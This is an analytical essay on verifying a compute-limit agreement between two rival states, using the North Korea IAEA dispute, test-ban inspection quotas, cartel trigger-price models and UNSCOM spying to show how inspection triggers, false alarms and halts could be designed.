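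Fixed deadlines also become too long as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If the parties cut the computation limit by the same factor to keep out equally capable models, a hidden cluster would reach the new limit in a third of the time. To keep the same margin, a ten-day deadline would have to shrink to about three days after one year and about 27 hours after two.

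The days a trigger saves matter most for clusters of about 1,000 to 30,000 chips, and only if B detects the run within days, or within a few weeks for the smaller clusters. For A's declared site, which has a higher limit, there is a small margin.

### North Korea, 1993

All of this assumes that the state lets the inspectors in. North Korea did not.

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 10 April 1992. The country reported its nuclear material on 4 May, and inspectors began checking the report that month. Their analysis did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea said it had separated. Two buildings seemed to hold waste from the separation, and according to an account published by the United Nations, measuring that waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had actually produced.

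Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the agency had first proposed an informal visit by officials, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. The agency had never before used a special inspection at an undeclared site. A North Korean minister answered that it would not be "normal" to take samples on the informal visit, but he did not refuse, and the cables that followed brought no positive reply. On 9 January 1993 the agency invoked the articles on special inspections. It sent a mission to Pyongyang later that month, and on 9 February Blix made a formal demand. North Korea rejected it, saying that the buildings were military.

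On 25 February the agency's board decided that access was "essential and urgent", according to the IAEA. Under the agency's standard agreement, a state must act without delay once the board makes that decision, even if the state has started a formal dispute. North Korea had until 31 March, according to The Independent. The United Nations account gives three months, which is hard to reconcile with what happened next. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the treaty allows on three months' notice.

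The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) noted that North Korea had given no positive response by the end of March and found it in non-compliance. The board also referred the case to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty.

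North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect. Over the next year it allowed only limited inspections, according to the IAEA, and in the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors, and put off full compliance. According to the Acronym Institute, that arrangement collapsed after Washington said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The next month Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, said North Korea had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. North Korea tested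 a nuclear weapon in 2006.

This case fits poorly with the claim that most delay comes from deciding. About eight months passed between the first inspections and the point when the agency moved to special inspections, and another 82 days passed before the finding of non-compliance. The agency spent part of the eight months analysing samples and part of it coaxing North Korea, but the published record does not clearly show how much time went to each.

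An automatic duty to admit inspectors within 24 hours would have shortened the coaxing and the 82 days. Under that rule, North Korea's silence about the informal visit would have counted as a refusal. Even if the duty had started only on 9 January, the breach would have been plain the next day, about eleven weeks earlier than it was. But inspectors would still have been shut out of the buildings. North Korea had also probably separated the plutonium before the first inspector arrived, so a quicker procedure could not have prevented that.

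### Arguing about whether the trigger occurred

North Korea never accepted that there was anything to explain. In a paper for the conference that reviewed the treaty, North Korea (1995) blamed one discrepancy on a calculation error by the agency's staff and another on the movement of liquid from a basic plutonium experiment into the waste tank. It also complained that Blix had demanded special inspections on 9 February, only a day after the inspectors who were supposed to redo the calculation reached Vienna.

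Those excuses may be false, but A could offer similar ones. The plutonium figure was inferred from samples and a model of how the plant had worked, much as the expected 35 megawatts is inferred from a declared workload and a model of how the chips run. If A disputes the model, a trigger has changed the dispute from whether A cheated to whether the reading crossed the line.

The new dispute is at least narrower. North Korea could argue about whether the agency had enough information, because its duty applied only if the agency judged that information insufficient. A would have to argue that an agreed formula gave a different answer, when both governments had the same meter readings. A could still dispute the formula's inputs, for example by revising the number of queries it says the site answered. The agreement should therefore fix the declared workload at the start of each week and ignore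 later revisions until after the inspection.

The agreement could also let inspections go ahead while the parties dispute the trigger. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council's deliberations on a challenge inspection "shall not delay the inspection process", although the Council can vote the inspection down in the first 12 hours. A and B could go further. If A thinks the meter was wrong, technicians could recalculate while the inspectors travel, and A could claim costs if the new figure showed it was right. A would risk showing inspectors something it should not have had to show, which is one more reason to settle the limits on access at signing.

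### After detection

A state that has been caught violating an agreement, or has refused inspection, may still gain more than it loses. Fred Iklé, a RAND strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on this problem while Washington and Moscow were negotiating a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that a good inspection system is not enough if a state thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

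*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's view of the possible responses to a violation. He had little faith in world opinion, because it forgets quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to sustain, since the injured state would have other policies it cared about more. He divided military responses into restorative ones, which return the injured state to the position it would have had without the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. He doubted that restoration could deter anyone, because a violator could gain by cheating and, if caught, would be no worse off than without the agreement.

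A little algebra shows why. Let *G* be the cheat's gain from a completed violation and *d* the detection probability, the chance that the other side catches it. If detection only restores the earlier position, the cheat expects to gain

(1 − *d*)*G*,

which is positive unless detection is certain. If the injured state also inflicts a loss *L*, cheating stops paying when

*L* > *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If a cheat has a 90 per cent chance of being caught, its loss from punishment has to be more than a ninth of what it stood to gain to deter it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the loss has to be more than the whole gain.

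Both results assume that detection comes in time to take the gain away. Daley points out that if monitoring catches a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of the run too late to stop it. The cheating state then keeps *G* whether or not it is caught, so the punishment has to exceed *G*/*d*. At a detection probability of 90 per cent, that is 1.1 times the gain, ten times what would be enough if B had stopped the run.

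This is a better argument for triggers than the time they save. B may never be willing to punish A severely, because that would hurt B too. Iklé wrote that any state that wanted to deter violations would have to make a "double sacrifice" by paying for more defence and risking a faster arms race. A trigger that stops a run halfway lets B rely on much milder penalties.

The clause also limits what A gains by refusing. Suppose that A ignores every request and finishes its run, and B responds only by lifting its own limit and starting the same run on an equally large cluster. Under the clause, A's refusal would be clear by about day nine, so A would lead by about nine days. If B had spent a month deciding whether to accuse A, the lead would be more than five weeks. A nine-day lead may still be worth having, but it is far less tempting than a five-week one, particularly as A would have destroyed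 the agreement to get it. The comparison assumes that B has the chips and staff ready, which it should confirm before signing.

### What a refusal proves

The usual reply to the objection about refusal is that a missed deadline, unlike 28 unexplained megawatts, is a breach that anyone can recognise.

In 1993 the IAEA could not prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, but it did not need to, because its board could find the country in breach for keeping inspectors out. An accusation about plutonium would have rested on laboratory work and, in part, on American satellite images. Roberts describes how often allies have doubted American evidence of cheating, from claims in the 1980s about "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia to the case for bombing a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. He adds that some of them find it convenient to argue about evidence rather than act on it. They don't have that excuse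 when a state refuses to admit inspectors.

China voted against the board's finding of a breach, though, and North Korea kept blaming the agency for the dispute. The finding also led to little action. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply, and it did not. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in persuading North Korea to accept the 1994 deal. If he was right, the refusal did eventually have consequences for North Korea. But the deal also gave it fuel and reactors, and while it paused plutonium production for about eight years, which was valuable, the outside world never got the inspection of the two buildings that it had asked for.

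The strength of a refusal as evidence of cheating also depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that after the alarm B puts the chance that A is cheating at 10 per cent, and that 80 per cent of cheating states would refuse inspection. If only 5 per cent of honest states would refuse, a refusal raises the chance that A is cheating to 64 per cent. If 30 per cent of honest states would refuse, because inspectors might see their model weights, it raises the chance to only 23 per cent. Good managed access eases that worry, so it makes refusals less likely and stronger evidence of cheating.

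A state that is cheating patiently would avoid refusing inspectors outright. It could agree to admit them and then delay their visas, or take them to the wrong building. North Korea did something similar when it neither accepted nor declined the informal visit. The agreement should set the hour after which anything short of access counts as a refusal.

The agreement should also specify the consequences. Daley wants the parties to settle graduated consequences in advance, such as more intrusive inspection or the suspension of each side's access to the other's markets. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, another state may sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres. A state that does so must normally try milder measures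 first, publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they act because the treaty's deadlines are short.

Those provisions might frighten a small country, but the United States and China are unlikely to believe a threat to strike each other's data centres, because a strike could start a war between nuclear powers. Trade measures are more credible, and B could prepare them to begin without a new decision. For example, B could stop selling A chips and renting it computing power on the day A misses its deadline, and both would have agreed beforehand that this would not breach any trade deal. Another rule in the draft would add pressure without sanctions by requiring the operator to switch off any set of chips about which the technical body cannot get enough assurance. If A kept them running, B would at least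 know from the meters that A was openly defying the agreement.

B has one advantage over the governments that faced North Korea, because in an agreement between two rivals the injured party is also the one that has to respond. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them.

Like North Korea, A could also give notice that it was leaving the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but that didn't resolve the question of the two buildings, because North Korea kept them closed during that time. A and B could agree that no notice of withdrawal takes effect while a trigger remains unresolved. A government determined to leave would ignore that rule too, but it could no longer claim to have left lawfully, and B's prepared measures would already be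 in force.

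## False alarms and what they cost

Most of the sites that set off a trigger will be innocent. North Korea refused access after inspectors had found real discrepancies in its accounts, but a weekly test at a thousand data centres would mostly turn up faulty meters and poor record-keeping. Each false alarm would burden an honest operator with anything from an hour of paperwork to several days of idle chips. A and B therefore have to attach lighter obligations to triggers that will be wrong more often.

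### One real alarm in 200

Suppose that the agreement between A and B covers 1,000 data centres and that the monitoring body tests each of them every week. The false-alarm probability is 1 per cent, so a site that is complying has a one in a hundred chance each week of setting off the alarm. Over a year, the monitoring body should expect

1,000 × 52 × 0.01 = 520 false alarms.

Suppose also that one site cheats for five weeks of the year, and that the detection probability is 50 per cent a week. That adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 true alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. (These figures are invented too.)

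The test is quite good, since a cheat has only about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of escaping it five weeks in a row. But a site that fails it is only about half of 1 per cent likely to be cheating. An official who hears that the test gives a false alarm only 1 per cent of the time may put that likelihood at 99 per cent, forgetting the base rate, which is how common cheating is. If a site cheats only once in ten years, about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

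Inspectors could not follow up that many alarms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. If all 1,000 sites were in one country and every alarm led to an inspection, the inspectors would use up the quota in two weeks. If they instead chose 20 of the year's alarms at random, they would have a 9 per cent chance of reaching the cheat. Automatic halts would be worse, because a four-day halt would cost the operator of A's site about $6 million, and 520 halts a year would cost about $3 billion, or less if most sites were smaller than A's.

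Testing more often would catch a cheat sooner, but a daily test with the same false-alarm probability would produce 3,650 false alarms a year.

The 28-megawatt excess at A's site is stronger evidence of cheating than the average alarm. Suppose that honest readings follow a bell curve around the declared figure and cross the alarm line, 7 megawatts above it, one week in a hundred. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is then about 3 megawatts. An excess of 28 megawatts is more than nine times that, so ordinary variation would practically never produce it. Either A is cheating or something specific has gone wrong, such as a broken meter or an undeclared climate simulation. If faults that large occurred at ten sites a year and cheating at one, the chance that A was cheating would be one in 11. The agreement could set two lines, so that a small excess led to a written explanation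 and a large one led straight to a further test.

### A second test

Raising the line would cut false alarms but let more cheating through. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve and that the cheat's readings are centred on the original line, as a 50 per cent detection probability implies. Raising the line until honest sites cross it only 0.1 per cent of the time would cut false alarms to 52 a year, but would also cut the weekly detection probability to 22 per cent.

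The alternative is to leave the line where it is and give every site that crosses it a second, different test. If this test confirms 2 per cent of the false alarms and 90 per cent of the true ones, about 10 false alarms and 2 true ones remain, so about one confirmed alarm in six is real. The table compares this with raising the line.

| Design | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Chance of catching the cheat within five weeks |
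|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false alarms | 520 | 2.5 | 97% |
| One test, 0.1% false alarms | 52 | 1.1 | 72% |
| One test, 0.02% false alarms | 10 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Two tests | 10 | 2.3 | 95% |

The last two designs produce equally few false alarms, but the second test catches the cheat more than twice as often. A dozen or so confirmed alarms would also fit under a cap of 20 inspections in most years, even if every site were in one country.

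This works only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. Repeating a measurement tends to cancel out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated meter. The clause between A and B already filters out most random errors by requiring seven consecutive days above the line. If each day's reading had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly exceeding the line, seven in a row would happen once in ten million weeks. But a meter that reads high on Monday will probably read high all week. The false alarms that survive the seven-day rule will therefore mostly have lasting causes, such as a faulty meter or a wrong estimate of chip efficiency.

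A second power meter would catch the first of those causes but miss the second. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that produced a false result in both tests, the number getting through each year would rise from 10 to 61, three times the cap. Re-running a sample of the logged work would be a better second test because it does not depend on A's meters and would show how much power the work really draws.

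The duties can then increase with the strength of the evidence. A first alarm would require only the written explanation, which the average site would have to send about once every two years. The sealed summary and the re-run would follow if the explanation left something unexplained. Inspectors would come, or part of the site would halt, only after a confirmed alarm or a missed deadline.

Confirmation takes time, and at A's site the re-run would leave only 17 hours to spare. While they wait, A and B could impose measures that are easy to undo, such as preserving the logs and capping traffic leaving the site.

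Confirmation also makes a refusal more informative. If 80 per cent of cheating states and 5 per cent of honest ones refuse, as before, the chance that a state is cheating is still only 7 per cent when it refuses after a first alarm, but 78 per cent when it refuses after a confirmed one.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have long experience with this problem, because a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or a powder can't measure it exactly. The IAEA compares the amount that a plant's books say it should have with the amount that its staff find when they take stock. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

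MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 safeguards glossary, "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material, should be zero at a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Any other result calls for investigation. At a plant that handles loose material, the agency expects a gap because measurements are imprecise. The same distinction applies to data centres. Chips are countable, so one missing chip could reasonably start an enquiry, but power readings need a margin for error.

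To set that margin, the agency's statisticians estimate the standard deviation of the measurements. They typically treat a gap as significant if it lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero. The threshold depends on the false-alarm probability, which they choose before running the test and generally keep small, for example 1 per cent, to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors must investigate.

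A bomb needs so little plutonium that measurement error at a large plant can hide the theft of enough to make one. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, it expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in the material balance. If such a plant handled 1,000 kilograms a year and took stock once, the standard deviation of its balance would be about 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. An alarm that an honest plant would set off one year in a hundred would need a threshold of about 23 kilograms, and a theft of 8 kilograms would have only a 6 per cent chance of setting it off. Lowering the threshold to 8 kilograms would raise that chance to 50 per cent, but an honest plant would then set off the alarm about one year in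 five.

Taking stock more often helps against a sudden theft, because each balance covers less material and the errors are smaller. It helps less against slow theft. A thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram every month could still hide the thefts in the monthly errors, much as a developer could hide 7 megawatts under the line at A's site. The IAEA therefore also adds up the gaps over several periods. The second trigger for A's site, which is based on energy, uses the same idea.

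The agency distinguishes between two ways of hiding a theft. A thief can leave the records alone and hope that the loss passes for measurement error, or falsify them so that the books balance, in which case only an inspector who measures the containers will find out. Similarly, developers can keep a hidden run too small to set off a power alarm, or they can pad the log until it accounts for all the power. A padded log would never set off a power alarm, so A and B would never test it if they re-ran work only after an alarm. They should also re-run some work at sites where there has been no alarm.

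When a result crosses the IAEA's threshold, the agency investigates further, up to a special inspection if necessary, but does not treat the crossing itself as a finding of violation. It also accepts that a single check can miss things. When choosing how many items to sample, it aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent at its standard low, medium and high settings. A weekly test that catches a cheat half the time would match the middle setting.

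### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators of a nuclear test ban tried to solve the false-alarm problem with a quota of inspections. Earthquakes can look like explosions, so every unexplained tremor in the Soviet Union was a potential alarm. In 1958, Eastern and Western experts meeting at a conference concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. According to the National Security Archive, their report was unclear about how the monitoring organisation would decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

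For the next five years, the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow each year. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send spies. It later returned to two or three. At talks in January 1963 the United States asked for eight to ten, as the Federation of American Scientists reported that March, and in February it went down to seven. Officials in Washington thought three were too few because seismologists could not reliably identify tremors.

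The two sides also disagreed about what the number of inspections was for. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complaining in January 1963 that the United States still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified tremors. He added that the Americans had halved their figure, which he took as evidence that the earlier one had no foundation. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, members of the Kennedy administration disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed. The US delegate also told the ENDC, the disarmament conference in Geneva, that the offer of seven inspections depended on particular arrangements for carrying them out.

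A worked example suggests the gap between three and seven inspections mattered less than the quality of the seismology. Suppose seismologists could not explain 100 tremors a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have a 3 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, three inspections would have a 30 per cent chance. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, which would raise these figures, but the comparison should still hold. A and B would likewise gain more from a good second test than from a few extra inspections.

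The negotiators avoided the problem by narrowing the treaty. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 2 July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The equivalent for A and B would be to limit only the training runs that everyone can see, which would leave out the hidden runs they worry about most.

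Daley also draws a warning from the test-ban debate. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects the same to happen over compute limits, with critics treating every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. If A and B write the false-alarm and detection probabilities into their agreement, they will at least argue about the same figures.

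### Punishment without proof

Inspecting a site after a confirmed alarm is fairly easy to justify, even if five in six of those alarms are false. A halt is harder to justify, because it imposes a penalty before anyone has shown that the operator did anything wrong. A penalty that falls mainly on innocent operators also might not deter violations.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels. Cartel members agree to produce less to keep prices high, but each could earn more by secretly producing extra. Members cannot see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand drops.

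In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, every firm stops holding back production for a fixed number of periods, which amounts to a price war, and then returns to the agreement. The price war happens whatever caused the low price, and nobody investigates. A firm tempted to produce extra has to weigh the immediate profit against the greater risk of a price war. If the firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the war well, producing extra isn't worth it.

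In equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Weak demand sets off every price war, and the firms know this. They still cut their prices, because if they ignored low prices they blamed on weak demand, cheating would become profitable and the agreement would collapse. So a penalty can deter cheating even if everyone who suffers it is innocent, as long as cheating would make the penalty more likely.

In an AI agreement, B should let the halt run its course even if it is almost certain that A's alarm is false, because a party that expects B to waive the halt has less reason to comply. A government that judged each case on its merits would often be tempted to waive the halt. Automatic halts remove that temptation, which is an advantage separate from their speed.

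Unlike a price war, a halt needs enforcement. In a price war, once the others stop holding back, each firm does best by doing the same, whereas a halt requires A to switch off its own chips against its own interest. A closer equivalent to a price war would be for B to suspend its side of the bargain for a few weeks, for instance by refusing to sell chips to A. Green and Porter also assume that the industry is stable and that the firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment. AI development is much less stable, but A and B could halt one site without halting the others.

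Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. Porter had studied the railways' cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, over the years 1880 to 1886, using price and other data that the economist Thomas Ulen had collected. Porter's estimates imply that a price war had about a 2.5 per cent chance of starting in any week of normal pricing, and that each war lasted about ten weeks. The railways would therefore have fallen into a price war about once a year and spent about a fifth of their time in one.

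Economists had usually seen such price wars as a sign that a cartel was failing. The model suggests that they can help keep a cartel going, and the railways' repeated return to high prices fits this. Green and Porter called the study "presumptive evidence", which seems fair because Porter was testing his own model and the method could, in the worst case, give misleading estimates. A price record also looks much the same whether a war began with weak demand or with a railway secretly cutting its prices.

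### What a four-week halt deters

A simple version of the model shows how long a halt needs to be. It uses these symbols:

- *c* is the value to a party of one ordinary week under the agreement, compared with a week under a halt.
- *g* is the extra value the party would gain by cheating for one week.
- *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next week.
- *α* is the false-alarm probability per week, and *β* is the detection probability per week. (The IAEA uses *β* for the opposite, the chance of missing a diversion.)
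- *T* is the length of the halt in weeks.
- *V* is the total present value of the agreement to a party that complies, counted from the start of an ordinary week.

A complying party gets *c* this week. Next week it starts another ordinary week with probability 1 − *α*, or begins a halt of *T* weeks with probability *α*. So

V = c + δ[(1 − α)V + αδᵀV],

which rearranges to

V = c / (1 − δ + αδ(1 − δᵀ)).

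A party that cheats for one week and then complies gets *c* + *g* this week, but faces a halt with probability *β* instead of *α*. Its total is

c + g + δ[(1 − β)V + βδᵀV].

Complying pays at least as well if this is no more than *V*, which simplifies to

g ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − δᵀ)V.

The difference *β* − *α* matters most, because a halt deters cheating only if cheating makes a halt more likely. A test that went off equally often for honest and dishonest parties would deter nobody.

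Suppose *δ* = 0.99, so that a benefit a year away is worth about 59 per cent of the same benefit today, and the halt lasts four weeks, with *α* = 0.01, *β* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. Then *V* is about 96, against 100 if there were no false alarms, so false alarms reduce the agreement's value to a complying party by about 4 per cent. The right-hand side of the condition is about 1.8, so a four-week halt deters cheating that would gain up to about 1.8 weeks' value.

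The table shows how the results change with the length of the halt, and when both tests must confirm the alarm before a halt begins. The second test reduces *α* to 0.0002 and *β* to 0.45.

| Length of halt | One test: gain deterred (weeks' value) | One test: cost to compliers | Two tests: gain deterred (weeks' value) | Two tests: cost to compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.9 | 2% | 0.9 | Under 0.1% |
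| 4 weeks | 1.8 | 4% | 1.8 | About 0.1% |
| 26 weeks | 9 | 19% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 52 weeks | 14 | 29% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Permanent | 24 | 50% | 44 | 2% |

With a single test, a year's halt would reduce the agreement's value to honest parties by more than a quarter. Using two tests would cut that loss to less than 1 per cent and be a stronger deterrent.

Later work on cartels supports this. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986) showed that some of the best arrangements in Green and Porter's model need only two levels of production. David Pearce, quoted in *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), explained that punishing more outcomes more mildly is generally less efficient because the test is then worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad.

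If A and B used one test and raised the line until false alarms fell to 0.02 per cent, an 18-week halt would deter the same 1.8 weeks' gain as the four-week halt, with losses from false alarms of 0.3 per cent instead of 4. But the few innocent operators who crossed the higher line would each lose four months' work, and their governments would be under great pressure to intervene. It would also be hard to confirm that the false-alarm probability was really 0.02 per cent, since nobody would have seen enough such readings.

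Unlike the members of a cartel, A and B can find out afterwards whether an alarm was false, and they can improve the bargain by making the length of the halt depend on the answer. Suppose the single test starts a halt, and inspectors then clear an innocent site within a week or extend a guilty site's halt to a year. If the inspectors never made a mistake, this would deter violations that gain up to about 20 weeks' value, and honest parties would lose about 1 per cent.

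The halt must also stay local. Suppose A had 500 sites and an alarm at any one of them stopped work across the country. With a single test, a complying A would face a false alarm in more than 99 per cent of weeks. Cheating would raise the chance of a halt by only about a third of a percentage point, so the threat of a halt would hardly deter it. Even with two tests, false alarms would start a national halt about once every ten weeks of normal work. If each halt lasted four weeks, A would lose more than a quarter of the agreement's value.

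### A lead that lasts

All these figures assume that the gain from cheating is modest. Suppose instead that one forbidden training run would give A a permanent lead. Even a perfect test would not make a short halt a sufficient penalty. If cheating always set off the alarm and honest behaviour never did, then *β* = 1, *α* = 0 and *V* = *c*/(1 − *δ*), and the condition becomes

g ≤ c(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

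Each of the *T* terms in the brackets is less than 1, so the right-hand side is less than *Tc*. A halt of *T* weeks therefore cannot deter a gain worth more than *T* ordinary weeks.

A permanent lead worth *x* a week has a present value of *x*/(1 − *δ*), or 100*x* when *δ* = 0.99. The four-week halt with the original test deters cheating for gains of up to 1.8, so a permanent lead worth 2 per cent of *c* a week would make cheating worthwhile. With a perfect test, it would take 4 per cent. Greater patience makes cheating harder to deter here, although it usually helps cooperation in models like this one. As *δ* approaches 1, the value of a permanent lead grows without limit, while the loss from a four-week halt never exceeds four weeks' value.

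Longer halts help if the lead is temporary. An advantage worth half of *c* a week for six months would have a present value of about 11.5 weeks of *c*. In the table, a 26-week halt would not quite deter a party from seeking that advantage under either design, but a one-year halt would.

An alarm can also stop the cheat from winning the lead at all. Suppose that the gain comes only when the run is finished, and that a halt interrupts the run, after which inspectors find and destroy it. In a five-week run, the cheat has a 3 per cent chance of passing all five weekly tests. In a week-by-week calculation using the original test, a four-week halt would deter the cheat from seeking a prize worth up to about 119 weeks' value, which is more than a permanent lead worth all of *c* a week. If the cheat gets the gain regardless, the same halt deters only gains worth up to 1.8 weeks' value.

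This result depends on inspectors finding every copy of the unfinished model, because otherwise A could resume from a checkpoint when the halt ended. It also depends on the length of the run. For a two-week run, the largest prize the halt would deter A from pursuing falls to about 11 weeks' value. If the run finishes before the first weekly test, the limit returns to 1.8.

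## How triggers can be abused

Abusing a trigger means using it for some purpose other than checking compliance. The abuser may want to spy, to stop a competitor's training run, to wear a rival down with lawful demands, or to halt work on both sides because the rival has more to lose. Lowering the probability of false alarms does little to prevent abuse, because accidental false alarms happen at random, while an abuser can choose the site and the week. With two tests, any one of the 1,000 data centres would have a confirmed false alarm by accident about once a century, but a person who could defeat both tests could arrange one just before a company released its new model.

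### Spying under cover of inspection

An inspection that starts automatically gives intelligence officers a predictable way into a rival's most valuable buildings. Something similar reportedly happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the job of ridding the country of chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. National governments lent and paid for almost all of its staff, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

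In January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UNSCOM inspectors' work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts that the Clinton administration confirmed installing equipment to intercept the services' coded radio messages, but said UNSCOM had asked for it. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest.

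In The Washington Post that March, Gellman (1999) described a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras and logs of their electricity use. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to pick up military communications between Iraqi commanders, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

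Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and would have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did had been in support of UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Gellman's sources said officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely. Yet an Iranian agent in Baghdad had already guessed from encrypted transmissions that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices.

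Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before either spying report appeared, and the inspectors left Baghdad just ahead of the December air strikes. The reports therefore affected later access less than it might seem, but they did make it much harder for UNSCOM to go back. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* noted that Russia wanted to abolish the commission, and later in 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, links that decision to allegations that Western intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to spy.

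Iraq refused to cooperate with UNMOVIC, calling it a repackaged UNSCOM, according to Arms Control Today's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*. The Inquiry instead attributes the refusal to Iraq's dislike of the terms on which the UN offered to suspend sanctions. Inspectors did not return until 2002. UNMOVIC's review found that, after monitoring was fully running, Iraq worked on banned missiles only while the inspectors were away. So the spying probably didn't cause the loss of access, but it gave Iraq a better excuse to prolong it.

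UNMOVIC tried to prevent a repeat by recruiting its own inspectors and letting intelligence flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security called the one-way flow shortsighted. A government that never hears what inspectors found at a site cannot tell whether its source was reliable, so its next tip is likely to be worse.

A and B would find this safeguard harder to copy, because each side's inspectors may work for the rival government. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to pass on only relevant information, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered.

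Checking the equipment is more practical. B's inspectors could bring two of every device, and A would pick one at random to take apart while B installed the other. If this took A's engineers 12 hours after an alarm, only five of the 17 spare hours at A's site would be left, so the two sides should examine the devices in advance and store them under joint seal. A's engineers could still miss something. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic entering and leaving a data centre without letting the verifier extract the operator's secrets, but it does not try to solve the problem of secret communication devices in the building, which was the difficulty in Iraq.

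### Faking a reading

Research on monitoring usually treats the operator as the adversary, who wants the meter to read too low, but a saboteur trying to set off a trigger would want it to read too high. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a meter that nobody can forge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that adversaries might attack meters, or the secure areas of chips, to forge data.

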